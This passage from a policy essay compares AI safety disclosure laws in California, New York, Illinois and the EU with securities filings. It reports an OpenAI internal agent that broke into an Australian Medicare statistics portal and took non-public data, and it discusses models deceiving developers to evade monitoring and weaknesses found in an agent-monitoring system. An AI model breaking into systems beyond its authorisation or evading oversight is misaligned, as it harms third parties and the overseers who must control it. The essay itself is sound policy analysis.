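| California permits | Yes | Collisions and, from 2015, test mileage and disengagements | Most of it, except trade secrets | Only proof of $5 million for damages |
| Cyber-incident law | Yes, once in force | Serious attacks and ransom payments | Anonymous findings | No |
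| Electricity regulation | Yes | Accounts, plant, operating costs, changes of owner | Most of it, with redactions; cybersecurity violations are secret | The utility, but rarely the funds behind it |

Safety spending and staffing is the only kind of information that none of these regimes supplies for AI. Rate cases come closest, because they can show what a utility spends on maintaining its lines, but they don't show what it spends on checking its models. None of the six regimes shows how many people a company employs to test its AI, or whether it has recently laid off half of them. The 10-K doesn't require these figures either, so the public doesn't lose them when a company goes private. A regulator could get them by asking the company, as Australia's did with X.

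## What AI laws make frontier developers report, whoever owns them

The regulators of medical devices, cars and electricity don't oversee general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude. The European Union has had reporting rules for these models since August 2025, and California since January 2026. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. These laws apply to companies that train large enough models, regardless of who owns the companies, but many of the reports go only to officials.

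### Who must report in California

California's law, SB 53, is a milder successor to the vetoed SB 1047. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to do that many. Later training counts towards the total, so a company can't stay below the threshold by improving an older model in small steps.

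Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include any companies under the same control. If a private-equity fund that controls a hospital chain with $2 billion in revenue bought an AI developer with $200 million, the developer would probably count as large, even though its own revenue hadn't changed. The buyout would then add duties under AI law, although buyouts usually end a company's duties under securities law.

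A private laboratory could raise $30 billion from investors, train an extremely capable model and sell nothing. Under the revenue test, it would not have to publish a safety framework or tell the state about the risks of its own use of the model. It would have to report serious incidents, but SB 53 would not penalize it for failing to, because the law's penalties apply only to large developers.

### What the public sees in California

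A large developer must publish a framework on its website that explains how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, protects its model weights and uses outside testers. A developer that doesn't follow its framework breaks the law, but it decides what to promise in it. It can weaken the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

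Developers must also publish a report with each new model. Smaller developers only have to give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarise how they assessed the risk of a catastrophe, what they found and to what extent outside evaluators took part. They can put this in a system card, the technical document that leading developers already published with their models before the law required a report. A buyer of OpenAI would still have to publish these reports, whereas Musk could lawfully stop Twitter's voluntary ones after he bought the company.

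A developer may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. By comparison, Alphabet paid $350 million to settle the shareholders' lawsuit over the Google+ bug. A private developer therefore faces much less legal risk from a careless system card than from a careless prospectus, while a listed company's investors might sue over either.

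### What only California's officials see

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and a person is hurt or killed as a result;
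- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this injures or kills someone;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or acting without meaningful human supervision to carry out a cyberattack or an act similar to a serious crime. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

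This definition would not cover the hypothetical hospital triage tool that underrated the signs of sepsis. The 40 deaths are below the threshold, but even 400 would not qualify, because a wrong medical score is not one of the listed kinds of conduct and no one has lost control of the model in the usual sense. The developer could lawfully leave the deaths out of its securities filings because they cost it too little money, and out of its reports to California because the definition does not cover this kind of accident.

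The legislature exempted the incident reports from California's public-records law on the grounds that details could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. From January 2027 the emergency office must produce a yearly report with anonymous, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. If the yearly report mentions two cases of deception, a hospital won't be able to tell from it whether either involved the model it uses.

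Large developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are confidential too. The law requires public model reports only when a developer makes a model available to others, so a developer could use a much more powerful model for its own research for a year before having to publish a report on it.

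Employees may be the best check on what companies tell the state. SB 53 bars developers from punishing safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it and normally share the complaints with directors every quarter. The protection mainly covers staff who manage these risks, though a more general California law covers other employees who report violations. SB 53 doesn't protect staff who go to a newspaper, and the attorney general will publish only anonymous totals of the reports.

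### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended version uses most of California's definitions and requires most of the same public documents. It has no section on whistleblowers, and its penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

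The text published by the New York State Senate gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer decides that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe one has. This starting point is stricter than the one in the SEC's rule on cyber incidents, because a developer can't extend the deadline by putting off the decision.

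New York also makes large developers disclose their owners, and private companies must disclose more than listed ones. A private developer must name everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years. A listed one has to name only owners of 50% or more, though its proxy statement should already identify the 5% holders. Developers must file the statement every two years, and sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially. OpenAI would have to name its foundation and its biggest investors. A fund that bought a frontier developer could not easily conceal its ownership by using a holding company like Hopper Parent, because the owners of a holding company normally count as beneficial owners of what it holds.

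The public may not see the owners' names. New York must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details, but the act doesn't specify whether the list will include owners. The act exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from freedom-of-information requests, but not ownership statements, so a journalist could at least request those statements.

A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive all these reports. *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026) reports that the office's first full-time hire is the official in charge of carrying out the act. The attorney general has since announced a unit to enforce the law, and registration is open, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office must issue a yearly report from 2028, again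 with incidents anonymized. It can also write rules that require developers to publish more, including information after an incident, so New York could make its system more open without a new law.

In California and New York, officials mostly have to take a developer's word for what it reports. Bommasani and colleagues had called for a "trust but verify" approach, but California's SB 53 only makes developers explain how they use outside evaluators. Illinois has addressed this weakness. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to make developers hire an independent auditor every year. The audits begin in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*), and developers must publish redacted versions (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*).

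### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and has no revenue test. The Act presumes that a model above that level poses "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A laboratory with $30 billion and no sales would be exempt from most of SB 53, but the Act would apply once it put its model on the European market.

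Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. Signatories send their safety framework and a detailed report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. They publish summaries of these documents only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Developers give the AI Office technical documentation, including details of the model's design, training and energy use, when it asks. They do publish a summary of the data used to train each model, which neither SB 53 nor a 10-K requires.

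The code gives developers two to 15 days to report an incident, depending on how serious the harm is. They have two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. These reports also go to officials. The EU's regulator has therefore received more information than California's, but the EU has made less of it public.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $25 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $750 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

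| Law | What the public sees | What only officials see |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Safety framework, risk summaries with each new model, anonymous yearly report on incidents | Incident reports, summaries of internal-use risks, whistleblowers' reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, plus a list of registered developers | Incident reports and internal-use summaries; owners' names unless the office releases them |
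| Illinois's law, from January 2027 | Redacted audit reports from 2028 | Details that developers remove from the audits |
| EU AI Act and code, in force since August 2025 and enforceable since August 2026 | Summary of training data; some summaries of frameworks and model reports | Full frameworks and model reports, technical documentation, incident reports |

### Models that developers use themselves

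California, New York and the EU all ask developers about internal use of their models without specifying exactly what to report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes 15 questions to fill this gap. The questions cover any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as writing training code or testing other models, even if customers can use it too. In its S-1, Anthropic warned investors about similar uses.

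Their questions cover what the models can do, what the company uses them for, what safeguards it has and who is in charge of them. Some would produce figures that outsiders could follow over time, such as the share of changes to a developer's training process that a human expert reviews. If that share fell from 90% in January to 60% in June, readers would know that people were checking less of the work. They would also ask whether models usually run without human direction for minutes, hours or days.

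Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish a general account and share the sensitive parts only with regulators or trusted outside evaluators. The public could learn what kinds of task the models do, how developers train them to behave well and how staff can raise concerns. Regulators would learn the details of monitoring systems, exactly where in the training process models work, and which employees have access to them. Precise figures on computing would also stay confidential in some cases, because if one company revealed that it had moved most of its chips to automated research, its competitors might rush to do the same.

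They want a new report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Developers could save effort by publishing redacted versions of the summaries they already have to send California.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that, under the proposal, a company that must publish its weaknesses may look for fewer of them, and that regulators can't easily check a report without access to the models. They still think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record can later prove them wrong. That seems optimistic for confidential reports, which competitors, journalists and independent researchers can't check against other evidence. Outside inspection would help more. David Rein of METR found several new weaknesses in part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents when he spent three weeks attacking it.

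### OpenAI and the Medicare breach

OpenAI is a good test of these laws because it is private, exceeds California's revenue threshold and uses its own agents heavily. By mid-October 2026 it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Yet Australia's government did not hear about one of the most serious incidents until September, almost three months after it happened.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament. On 19 June, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get private data from one government body, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data.

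OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed the agency that runs Australia's Medicare. OpenAI said the model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file, but that the company had found no evidence of access to patients' records. It sent the email to an address meant for tips from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office did not hear for nine days, so the government was responsible for some of the delay. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI* (Kobie, 2026) reports the prime minister's criticism of the company.

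SB 53 was in force throughout, but it probably didn't require OpenAI to tell anyone about this breach. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and nothing in the published account suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI to avoid its monitoring. Even if the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had until about 27 August to send California a confidential report. California can pass such reports to its own legislature and agencies and to the US government, but the law doesn't mention foreign governments.

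New York's law probably would not have covered the breach, because it uses the same definition of an incident as California's. If it had covered the breach and been in force, its 72-hour reporting deadline would have fallen around 15 August. New York's office is allowed to share reports with "other governmental entities", which might include Australia, but it doesn't have to.

The EU code comes closest, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches. If this breach was serious enough, the five-day reporting deadline would have fallen around 17 August. But the AI Act mainly covers models on the European market, while this agent was internal and the victim was in Australia. Any report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, which would not have had to publish it. Australia had no AI safety law, though its government now plans one for 2027.

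Securities law would not have required OpenAI to disclose the breach even if the company had been listed. The Form 8-K item on cyber incidents covers harm to a company's own systems and information, not a break-in by its agent into someone else's systems. The breach was also very unlikely to be material to a company of OpenAI's size.

None of these laws required OpenAI to publish the 19 cases as such. Some of them may have required a confidential report, for example if an agent had deceived the company to get around its monitoring, and others may have belonged in the risk summary for a new model. SB 53 did require OpenAI to publish a safety framework and risk summaries for its new models, and to file confidential summaries on internal use. The law therefore guarantees a general account of how OpenAI manages danger, but the public still depends largely on OpenAI's willingness to disclose what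 went wrong, and a new owner could stop the case reports at any time.

### Bills in Congress

The state laws may not last, because several proposals in Congress would override them. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

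A separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act, could create the first comprehensive federal system for overseeing frontier AI, according to Restrepo (2026) in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*. Senate negotiators have worked on a draft that would require AI companies to take reasonable care to prevent harm, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

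Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. Any still pending when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

A federal law could improve on state laws if it made developers publish more. But if Congress overrode SB 53 and sent the new audits only to officials, American law would no longer guarantee the public a safety framework or a risk summary. Developers might keep publishing them voluntarily, and the EU's rules would still apply. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests a less drastic way for officials to deal with several states collecting separate reports. States would exchange the reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use, though the public would see no more than it does now.

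### AI laws and filings compared

What AI laws require companies to report overlaps very little with what filings cover. The laws mostly cover a company's models and how it manages the danger from them, while filings mostly cover its money, contracts and managers.

| Subject | AI laws | Securities filings |
|---|---|---|
| Method of assessing catastrophic risk | Public framework, with summaries for each new model | Usually general warnings |
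| Changes to safety policy | Public within 30 days, with reasons | Only if material |
| Risks from internal use | Confidential summaries every three months | Only if material |
| Incidents | Confidential reports; public totals without names | Public and with the company's name, but only if material |
| Owners | New York, for private developers above all | Holders of more than 5% |
| Accounts and debts | Nothing comparable | Audited every year |
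| Suppliers | Nothing comparable | Major contracts and commitments |
| Deals with insiders | Nothing comparable | Those above $120,000 |
| Litigation | Nothing comparable | Material cases and expected losses |
| Number of safety staff and their budget | No figure required | No figure required |

The documents SB 53 requires are better than a 10-K for readers who want to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The developer has to publish them when it releases the model, whether or not the danger would cost shareholders money. A public company can file its 10-K almost a year after the release and mention only that customers might misuse its products.

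Securities filings reveal more than reports under AI laws about whether a company can afford to keep its promises. Anthropic disclosed its commitments to buy computing in its S-1, and SpaceX disclosed a reserve for lawsuits in its own. No AI law requires OpenAI to publish either kind of information. Suppose one of OpenAI's directors also owned a large part of a start-up that sold it $1 billion of chips. If OpenAI were listed, it would report the deal to shareholders in its proxy statement. SB 53 would not require OpenAI to mention the deal, even if the director had voted to spend the money on chips instead of safety testing.

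Readers can spot some problems only by comparing a developer's safety disclosures with its financial accounts. A developer might announce that it will rely less on outside evaluators, and explain under SB 53 that its own tests have improved. If its accounts for the same quarter showed that it was running out of cash, readers would have good reason to doubt the explanation. They could make that comparison for Anthropic, and to some extent for Google and xAI through their parent companies' accounts, but not for OpenAI, because they wouldn't have its accounts.
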